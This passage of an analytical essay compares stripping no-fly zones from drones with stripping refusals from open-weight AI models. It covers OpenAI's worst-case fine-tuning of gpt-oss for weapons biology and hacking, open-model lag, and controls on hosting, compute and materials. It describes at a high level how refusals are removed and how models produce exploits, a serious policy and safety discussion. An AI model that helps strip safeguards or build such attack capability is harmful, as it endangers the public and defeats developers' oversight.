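Ownership is another motive. In 2017, Vice's *Drone Pilots Are Buying Russian Software* described the dispute as one about property rights. That July, DRONELIFE quoted another website's complaint that owners could hardly be expected to accept losing "functionality that they paid for". The complaint is stronger when an update removes something the drone could do when it was sold than when the buyer knew about the limit before buying.

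People mostly have their drones unlocked for leisure, according to Luo Tien, an architect with two drones quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Thrill-seeking drone owners and their hackers under threat of jail*. Beijing bans drones from its entire urban area, so residents have to travel to the outer suburbs to fly legally. One hacker in Fujian had unlocked drones for 21 owners and earned 6,850 yuan, about 326 yuan (roughly $45) per owner. An engineering professor told the newspaper that some people might also modify a drone to get information, or even to spy.

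None of these sources counted how many owners had each motive, and owners have good reason to claim respectable ones. The sources do show that removing a limit is a poor test of whether an owner is dangerous. Someone who removes a height limit to get a better view can still endanger an aircraft, but poses a different problem from someone who wants to hit one.

### What a weak limit can still be good for

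A limit that eventually fails can still be valuable if most of the harm would come early. The economist William Volckmann studied 86 games released with Denuvo's anti-piracy protection between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to heise online's *Games*. The FPS Review's *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds* quotes his estimates that a game lost about 20 percent of its total revenue on average when pirates defeated the protection very early, and close to zero when it lasted at least 12 weeks. Most people who will buy a game do so soon after its release, so publishers don't need permanent protection.

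Drones sometimes have a similar deadline. An airspace closure around a wildfire may last only days, so a limit that takes a pilot a week to remove would keep the drone out until the closure ended. Models generally have no such deadline. If people would misuse a model at a steady rate for two years, delaying removal by a week would prevent only about 1 percent of the harm. The delay could be worth more if somebody used the time to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the model could help attack. But people can remove refusals from many models within minutes, which is too fast for anyone to prepare.

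Small inconveniences can deter people for longer than delay does, because they affect each new user. Tom's Hardware noted that players who used the new method against Denuvo had to turn off important security features on their computers. VGC reported that some players were unwilling to give a hacker's software such deep access. An altered drone app carries a similar risk, since its buyer has to trust a stranger with a phone and an aircraft. But tool makers compete to reduce the inconvenience. The game pirates soon dropped one of the most worrying requirements, and popular distributors that had refused their releases then began to carry them. An AI model with its limits removed may involve hardly any inconvenience, because the download works much like any other.

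Removing a limit can also help to prove that somebody broke a rule on purpose, because it makes an accident harder to claim. On 30 November 2024, detection systems at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California picked up a drone that flew over the base for nearly an hour and climbed almost a mile. Security staff found Yinpiao Zhou in a neighbouring park with the drone inside his jacket. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California's *Northern California Man Arrested for Allegedly Flying Drone Over and Photographing Vandenberg* (2024), his phone showed that he had searched for the base's drone rules about a month earlier and exchanged messages about hacking the drone to fly higher. KEYT's *Chinese national pleads guilty to flying modified drone* (2025) adds that he admitted downloading software to bypass the drone's no-fly zones.

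Besides the modification, investigators had the search for the rules, Zhou's admission and aerial photographs of the base. They had all of this evidence because the base's own equipment had detected the flight. Brading reports in *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch* that Zhou pleaded guilty to the airspace violation. The modification helped to show that he meant to fly there, but not why he wanted the photographs.

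James Zimmerman, an American lawyer in Beijing, objected to treating modification itself as a sign of criminal intent. He told the South China Morning Post that spying would show such intent but filming friends at the Great Wall would not. His objection becomes stronger as modification spreads. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 percent of pilots who intend to enter a forbidden area have removed the limit, compared with 2 percent of other pilots. Finding a modified drone then multiplies the odds of bad intent by 80/2, or 40. If a cheap app raises the second figure to 20 percent, the multiplier falls to 4, so sharing the app makes modification weaker evidence of bad intent as well as making the limit a weaker barrier.

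### What a weak limit can cost

People may trust a limit too much. A pilot whose drone takes off normally may assume that the flight is legal, although DJI's height limit was far above the legal one. In the CAA survey, 67 percent of drone users were confident that they could follow the rules, but only 20 percent could name the legal height limit. This suggests that many pilots wouldn't notice what a limit failed to cover, though the survey doesn't show that onboard limits caused their confidence. Tests of a model with its refusals intact can likewise make its maker overconfident.

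False assurance comes from how people describe a limit, so a maker can avoid it by keeping the limit and describing it honestly. A drone maker can state in its app that permission to take off is not legal permission, and an AI developer can test its model with the refusals removed. But a maker who wants to reassure regulators or customers has little incentive to advertise a limit's weaknesses.

The burden on lawful users is harder to answer, because it grows as the limit gets stronger. Tom's Hardware lists complaints from paying customers about games with Denuvo, including a cap on activations, checks that need an internet connection, and slower performance, which the company denies causing. Someone with an unprotected copy avoids at least the first two. Biddle and colleagues had predicted this problem for music, where they thought a protected song was strictly less attractive than a free,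 unrestricted copy and a seller would probably earn more by leaving the protection off.

Volckmann's results count against that prediction for new games, since protection preserved an estimated 15 percent of total revenue on average. But he found little justification for keeping it beyond three months, because by then it protects almost no sales and still annoys customers. A publisher can drop the protection at that point, but a drone maker can't drop an airport zone, because a collision is as harmful in the product's third year as in its first week. The maker can reduce the burden on owners by correcting bad data quickly and giving permitted pilots immediate access. This would also reduce removals by owners like Aitken, who had no wish to fly near the wildfire.

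Aitken wrote that in 2020 Autel, Yuneec and Skydio sold drones without any geofence, so a DJI customer who disliked the limit could buy one of those. A voluntary limit then puts its maker at a disadvantage and leaves the most motivated customers unrestricted. It can still stop unaware pilots, who probably don't choose a drone by its geofence, but its maker gets complaints that competitors don't.

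Owners also have a claim to repair and study what they bought. iFixit's *DJI Neo teardown* found that the propellers and batteries of this $200 drone were easy to replace, but that locked calibration software hindered more serious repairs. Someone who breaks that lock may only want a working camera. A maker could open the calibration software to owners and keep the map of no-fly zones locked, since repairing a camera doesn't require flying in restricted areas. If one lock protects both, people who want to make repairs have a reason to break it, and any tool they publish may also remove the no-fly zones.

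Research is a harder case, because locking a model's weights would also stop independent researchers who remove its refusals in order to measure its dangers. The maker could give selected researchers an unlocked copy, but it would then be choosing who may look for its mistakes. Researchers can often publish their measurements without releasing the stripped model, so the public learns of the dangers but casual users would still have to remove the refusals themselves.

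## What protects the public if the onboard limit is assumed to be gone?

After an owner removes a drone's no-fly zones or a model's refusals, the safeguards that keep working are those the same owner can't switch off. Safeguards the owner can switch off may still catch careless people, but they add little against owners who removed the limit. Being out of the owner's control isn't enough by itself, since a radar the owner can't switch off doesn't help if nobody watches it.

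### Remote ID

When DJI defended dropping its enforced no-fly zones, it listed Remote ID among the tools regulators now had. Since September 2023, most drones that need registration in the United States have had to broadcast their identity and location in flight. According to the FAA, the message contains at least an identifier (the drone's serial number or a session number), the position and height of both the drone and its control station, the drone's speed, an emergency status and the time. Rupprecht Law's *remote identification*, a law firm's guide, notes that most personal wireless devices can receive the broadcast.

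The position of the control station is probably the most useful part for police, because the pilot is usually holding it. The serial number helps afterwards because the FAA can use it to look up the owner. The drone's registration must include that number, according to the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations.

Recreational drones under 250 grams are a large exception because they don't need registration and so don't have to broadcast, as National Law Review's *New Drone Rule Requiring Remote Identification Taking Effect September 16* explains. Drones flown commercially need registration at any weight. A hobbyist can therefore fly a small drone over a park without broadcasting, while an estate agent who uses the same model to photograph a house has to broadcast. Pilots may also fly without the broadcast equipment in FAA-recognized areas, as long as they keep the drone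 in sight.

Remote ID can't be relied on here because the drone itself sends the signal, so an owner could disable that too. The American rule requires the equipment to work from take-off to shutdown, bans flying a drone on which it has been disabled, and requires a pilot whose drone stops broadcasting to land as soon as practicable. A pilot who ignores the law on closed airspace can ignore these duties too. The rule also requires makers to design the function to resist tampering, according to a copy on CustomsMobile, but that only makes tampering harder.

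DJI's drones broadcast their own identification signal, DroneID, before Remote ID became compulsory. *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues) showed that an owner could turn the signal off or make it report a false position for the pilot. It also described firmware flaws that let someone forge a drone's serial number. DJI fixed the bugs the researchers reported. A false signal can be worse than none because it may send police to the wrong place or the wrong owner.

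The same researchers showed that DroneID was not encrypted, although DJI's earlier statements had suggested that only the authorities could read it. Anyone with cheap radio equipment could find the pilot. Remote ID has the same drawback because it is public by design, so a law-abiding pilot who worries about angry strangers has a reason to want it off.

An owner may also remove the no-fly zones and the identification signal together, as the "1001" firmware did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that no-fly zones and Remote ID each miss 10 percent of bad flights. If the failures were independent, only 1 percent would escape both. If everyone who gets past the zones uses firmware like "1001", 10 percent escape both, and Remote ID adds no protection.

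Remote ID adds some protection against pilots who haven't tampered with their drones, such as one who dismisses a warning near an airport. Flying reported that pilots without Remote ID face fines or suspensions, and a pilot who is broadcasting his position has some reason to follow the rules.

### Detecting a drone that broadcasts nothing

Radar, cameras and microphones detect the aircraft itself, and an owner can't turn them off by changing the drone's software. Other sensors pick up the radio link between the drone and its controller. These sensors are harder to evade than Remote ID because most pilots need the link to fly, but a drone following a pre-programmed route may not use one.

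Much of the equipment people call drone detection only picks up identification signals, so it misses any drone that doesn't send them. The AeroScope receivers in Tampa and Dallas worked this way, and so, it seems, does a system in the Chinese city of Kunshan. Caixin's *China Tightens Rules for Freewheeling Drone Hobbyists* (2026) describes the Kunshan system as helping police to track operators quickly.

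Radar has a different weakness, since it detects an object but doesn't identify its owner. It works best in combination with Remote ID, because guards can set aside the drones that identify themselves and concentrate on the rest. How well this works depends on how many innocent drones are silent, meaning that they don't broadcast an ID. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a radar near an airport detects 100 drones in a month, of which 68 broadcast, 30 are exempt because they are light, and 2 have had their signal removed. Then 2 of the 32 silent drones, or about 6 percent, have been altered. If a lower weight threshold made 27 of the 30 light drones broadcast, the share would be 2 in 5, or 40 percent. This is a good argument for the European Commission's proposal to require identification above 100 grams, even though the rule wouldn't affect the two altered drones.

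Detection protects people only if somebody can act on it. An airport can hold its aircraft until a drone has gone, which keeps passengers safe even if nobody catches the pilot, but this is expensive. INTERPOL's *Defending against drones in the air and at sea* counts more than sixty sightings of unauthorised drones over civilian airports or military sites in eleven European countries between September and November 2025. The sightings led to closures, disrupted flights and significant losses. Some may have been mistakes, as many American sightings were. A second sensor that confirms or rules out a drone can therefore be worth having just to avoid closing a runway over a false sighting.

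The equipment also works only where it is installed. Guards could find Yinpiao Zhou because Vandenberg Space Force Base had the equipment. But Peter Akemann took off from an ordinary parking structure in Santa Monica, and investigators had to start from the wreckage.

### China's campaign against altered drones

China relies more on registration and the police. Technical standards require makers to build identification into the drone, and since 1 May 2026 buyers have had to register their identity before flying a new drone. Existing operators got 12 months to comply. Pilots also need permission to fly in most places, and Caixin reports that the authorities now track drones from the point of sale.

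If the owner can remove built-in limits, the public can't rely on anything the maker builds into the drone, including Remote ID. A record of who bought which drone still helps, because the government holds it and it exists before the owner can alter anything. The record is less useful for second-hand and home-made drones, or when police have neither a recovered drone nor a signal to match with it.

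The penalties increased in January. Article 46 of China's revised law on public security offences allows 5 to 10 days' detention for serious violations of the airspace rules, according to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site. On 6 January, police in Beijing gave a man five days' detention for flying without approval. Ordinary violations bring fines of 200 to 500 yuan ($29 to $71), and police have confiscated some drones (Caixin's *China Drone Sales Slump as Police Tighten Grip on Unauthorized Flights* (2026)).

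Altering a drone can lead to a criminal charge. Huanqiu described a man surnamed Chen who bypassed his drone's height limit and flew it above 3,200 metres to film. Police suspected him of endangering public safety by dangerous means.

On 18 May 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published ten cases about altered flight controls. In some, people had removed height limits and no-fly zones for others, or changed drones' factory payload settings, to make money (Xinhua's *China vows crackdown on illegal drone flight system tampering* (2026)). Police had taken what Chinese law calls criminal compulsory measures, such as detention or bail, against all the suspects, and were still investigating. Unmanned Airspace's *China arrests multiple suspects for alleged illegal drone use* reports 16 arrests between January and March in the "Clean Skies" campaign, which the ministry had launched in December.

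The two state outlets that covered the announcement differ on how settled the law is. Xinhua quoted an official saying that a private removal service "may constitute a criminal offense". *China cracks down on illegal drone hacking* (Global Times, 2026) reported that the ministry considers such a service illegal and criminal. The eight-month sentence in Shenzhen in June shows that at least some of these cases end in prison.

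The ministry gave three reasons: drones without height limits may collide with airliners, drones without no-fly zones may film military sites, and overloaded drones are likely to crash. A sensor at an airport would not prevent the last danger, because it doesn't depend on where a drone flies.

There is little evidence of how well the campaign has worked, because no one has published counts of unlawful flights before and after it. The altered copy of DJI's app was still on sale in October, five months after the announcement, for as little as 3 yuan, though sellers may have become fewer or more cautious.

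Part of the problem may be that the fines are too small. If police caught one unlawful flight in 50 (a hypothetical rate) and fined the pilot 500 yuan, each unlawful flight would cost him 10 yuan on average, about the price of the most expensive copies of the app. Ten days in detention is a much stronger deterrent, and so is a criminal record for a seller.

The burden on lawful owners is easier to see. Caixin reported that drone sales had fallen by nearly 50 percent since mid-2025, and that makers had cut their stocks and research spending. The fall began months before the "Clean Skies" campaign, but Caixin blamed police scrutiny that was already increasing. Huanqiu acknowledged a "drone panic" in which people told each other online that anyone who flew would be caught or fined. It blamed misreadings and jokes, and insisted that the police were targeting a very small minority.

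Lawful pilots still had some reason to be nervous. In developed provinces, flying in about 85 percent of the airspace requires an application, and some regions ban drones within 50 km of an airport, so a hobbyist there can break the law without altering the drone. If people respond by giving up flying, accidents will also fall, which may make the prosecutions look more effective than they are. Scarce airspace also creates demand for tools that remove the limits. Shanghai has tried to make approval easier with an app and designated drone zones, which might reduce that demand more cheaply than arrests.

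### Punishing the flight or the alteration

American Remote ID rules apply to the flight, so an owner who disables the signal at home breaks them only when he takes off. They don't cover no-fly zones, which were DJI's own idea, so a pilot who removes those but leaves the signal alone doesn't break the Remote ID rules. If he then flies into closed airspace, he breaks a different rule, and Zhou pleaded guilty to that offence.

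China also targets people who remove a drone's limits, even if they never fly it. This approach suits the trade, since one man in Shanghai had made over 400 sales. Europe takes a milder approach, treating a business that alters a drone as its manufacturer, with a manufacturer's duties.

Prosecuting sellers is efficient while buyers need help removing the limit. It is much less effective once a free tool is available or if the seller lives abroad. A ban on alteration also affects pilots like Paul Aitken, who wanted to override a faulty restriction, and people who only want a smoother flight mode. The American approach leaves them alone until they fly somewhere they shouldn't, but police then have to find out about the flight.

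### Testing a model as if its refusals were gone

Nobody can detect what a model is doing on a private computer. The decision whether to publish its weights is therefore the maker's last safeguard that owners cannot remove, and it makes sense to base that decision on what owners could modify the model to do.

Makers had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures only the version the maker releases. They worked at OpenAI and attacked gpt-oss-120b themselves before the company released it.

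The OpenAI team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The team first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained one copy, which could use a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology relevant to weapons, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. OpenAI did not release either copy.

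One biology test shows why the exercise was necessary. The version for release scored zero because it refused to write the long answers required about the stages of making a biological threat. The trained copy scored above the human expert level of about 20 percent. On a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, the copy remained below the experts even after training on data made for that task.

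The team compared the biology copy with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| Biology test | Trained copy against o3 | Trained copy against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About level with Moonshot's Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek's R1 |
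| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Solving problems in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average the copy did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

Extra training hardly improved the hacking copy. It practised on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, every model failed unless it got hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help, and browsing helped with only 4 percent of the tasks. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make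 that many attempts when searching published code for weaknesses, but they would be conspicuous on a live system.

### How OpenAI reached its decision

Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the High level of danger in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level. The trained copy was weaker than o3 on most tests, so it was probably below High as well. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed.

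The model card also asks whether the release would add much to what people could already download. Let *A* be the model's dangerous ability after the worst attack the maker can devise, *T* the level the maker considers unacceptable, and *B* the ability of the best open model already available. The maker can then release the model if

*A* < *T*, and *A* − *B* is small

Neither condition involves refusals. The maker can still train the model to refuse, for the benefit of ordinary users, but that training doesn't count toward the decision.

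The second condition is dangerous if used alone. If each new model is 3 points better than the last and everyone considers 3 points acceptable, ten releases raise the best open model by 30 points without any maker taking a large step. The fixed level *T* matters because of this risk, which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues warned about.

The comparison with other open models was probably too harsh on gpt-oss, because the team did not give those models the same training. But the estimate of *A* may be too low, because the team used small data sets and simple tools, and didn't try putting back the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI had cut several of its biology data sets roughly in half, a much milder step than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, and saw no clear effect on the model's scores.

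OpenAI's estimate had some margin because the company used its best training methods, which few attackers had in August 2025. That margin will shrink as better methods become common, because people will still have copies of the weights.

### Later open releases

Open models have since become far more capable, especially at hacking. Moonshot, a Chinese company, announced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes the company's unusually frank account of the model's hacking ability. That ability had grown steadily during later training, partly from security material mixed in with general data. Moonshot removed the security material before the open release and kept ordinary programming.

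It then compared the result with a version trained on everything. The task was to write a working attack on a recently disclosed weakness in real software, with three attempts allowed. The unfiltered version succeeded in 90.5 percent of cases and the released one in 81.0 percent. Removing the data doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, but a tool that works four times out of five is still very useful to an attacker. The comparison does not show how much of the difference an owner could recover with further training. Texts on computer security are much easier to find than accurate texts on biological weapons.

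Moonshot justified the release by saying that it didn't want open weights to extend what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard resembles OpenAI's second condition, but it is weaker because it compares an open model with closed ones, and only the closed models have a company watching for misuse. Moonshot also argued that the release helps defenders, for instance when they check old code that nobody reviews, and Hugging Face's experience in July supports this.

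*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind the open Inkling models, proposes a broader test that covers both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. It also proposes releasing models in stages while defenders prepare. Considering the world's readiness is sensible, since the same hacking ability does less harm if people have already fixed the vulnerable software. But readiness is harder to assess than the model's safety, and a company that wants to release a model is not the ideal judge.

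Some open models have hardly any onboard limit to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks when the non-profit SaferAI tested it on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses.

### How much time withholding weights buys

When a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, outsiders can't alter them unless somebody steals them. This protection is temporary, because sooner or later another company publishes the weights of a model that is just as good.

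*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, it counted the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index to the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
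| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, when Raschka published his figures. He notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case their staff had longer to prepare than the table shows.

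Open-weight models seem to lag further behind the frontier in hacking. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put this lag at 6 to 7 months, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two organisations used different tests and models, so their figures don't show whether the lag has since changed.

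Restricting a strong closed model can still help protect the public if defenders make good use of the months before open models catch up. A software company with early access to the model can find and repair many weaknesses before attackers have an equal tool. If defenders do this, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) goes too far in arguing that open models have come close enough to make the dispute over restricting Anthropic's Mythos pointless. But customers must also install the repairs, and The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag gives defenders less time. Three to seven months is very little time to replace old hospital equipment or prepare for a new disease.

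No single country can control the lag either. If American companies had published no weights this year, the best open model on 3 December would still have been the Chinese K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. If Chinese companies had published none, the lag would have been at most 177 days, the figure for the American model Ergo. An agreement between both countries would lengthen the lag further, but it would also take open models away from defenders and researchers.

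A government can use export controls to withhold weights that a company would otherwise publish. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once the weights are public, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A rule that applies before publication easily meets that condition, because the developer still holds the weights. After publication, the state has to find something to restrict that the owner still needs from someone else.

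### Hosting sites and rented computers

A would-be owner needs somewhere to download the model. A site such as Hugging Face can take down models whose limits have been stripped out, and the people who want them can't overrule that decision. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers mistakes by distributors as well as by developers and governments. Copies survive elsewhere, so taking a model down mostly stops casual owners.

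A hosting site could do more by acting earlier, for example by refusing to host a powerful new model until its maker has published results from testing it with its refusals removed. Makers want the audience that a large site provides, so they would have some reason to comply. A maker could still avoid the requirement by distributing the files from its own server.

K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion weights, so most people who want to run it, altered or not, have to rent computers from a company. That company can check who its customers are and cut them off, and customers can't change its records. It may not be able to tell what a customer is running without looking into private data, which hospitals and law firms would rightly resist. Identity checks are less intrusive, and they at least give police a lead after a crime.

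This protection also weakens over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that still holds, by late 2027 a private computer will be able to do what today needs a rented data centre, and no outside company will be able to see what it is doing.

### Legal duties on people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, including documenting how they trained them. Someone who modifies such a model can also become a provider. European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

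Removing refusals takes far less than that. Even the long attack in *Deep Ignorance* used only about 0.06 percent as much text as the original training, so it would have had to be some 600 times longer to reach the threshold. Direct editing involves no training. The threshold makes sense as a way to spare small businesses that adapt a model to their needs, but it measures effort, and the most dangerous modification is among those that require the least effort.

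The law could instead require anyone who publishes a modified model to test whether it still refuses to help with weapons. This would alert honest companies that had accidentally weakened their model's refusals. An anonymous uploader would ignore the requirement, much as sellers of altered drone apps ignore Chinese law. Authorities would have to identify him before they could enforce it, and they would have no visible event like the drone over the air base to prompt an investigation.

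### Controls on materials

An attacker who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon needs materials and equipment as well as information, and some suppliers can check him. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each sequence with a list of dangerous ones, and a chemical supplier can ask why a new customer wants a precursor for explosives or poison. Suppliers run these checks on their own premises, so changing a model's weights doesn't affect them. The checks work equally well against someone who learned the method from a textbook.

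The weakness of supplier checks is that some suppliers may not make them. If 19 out of 20 suppliers check their customers, someone who orders once from a random supplier will be checked 95 percent of the time, but someone who keeps trying will find the one that doesn't check. A law that covers every supplier therefore protects the public much better than a voluntary scheme that covers most of them. A better model might also suggest ways to do without the controlled materials, so regulators would have to keep their lists of those materials current.

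The OpenAI study offered some support for concentrating on this stage. The study's trained model had extensive biological knowledge, but in 2025 it was worse than experts at identifying why a laboratory procedure had failed. Later models may have narrowed that gap, but they still can't supply the materials.

Hacking has no such stage, because the attacker needs only a computer and a target with a weakness. The outside layer of protection is whoever repairs the target. Epoch AI's October work on the Firefox browser shows how quickly that repair now has to happen. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The fixes would have stopped these attacks on any computer that had them, but until users received the update, the published fixes mainly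 helped attackers find the weaknesses.
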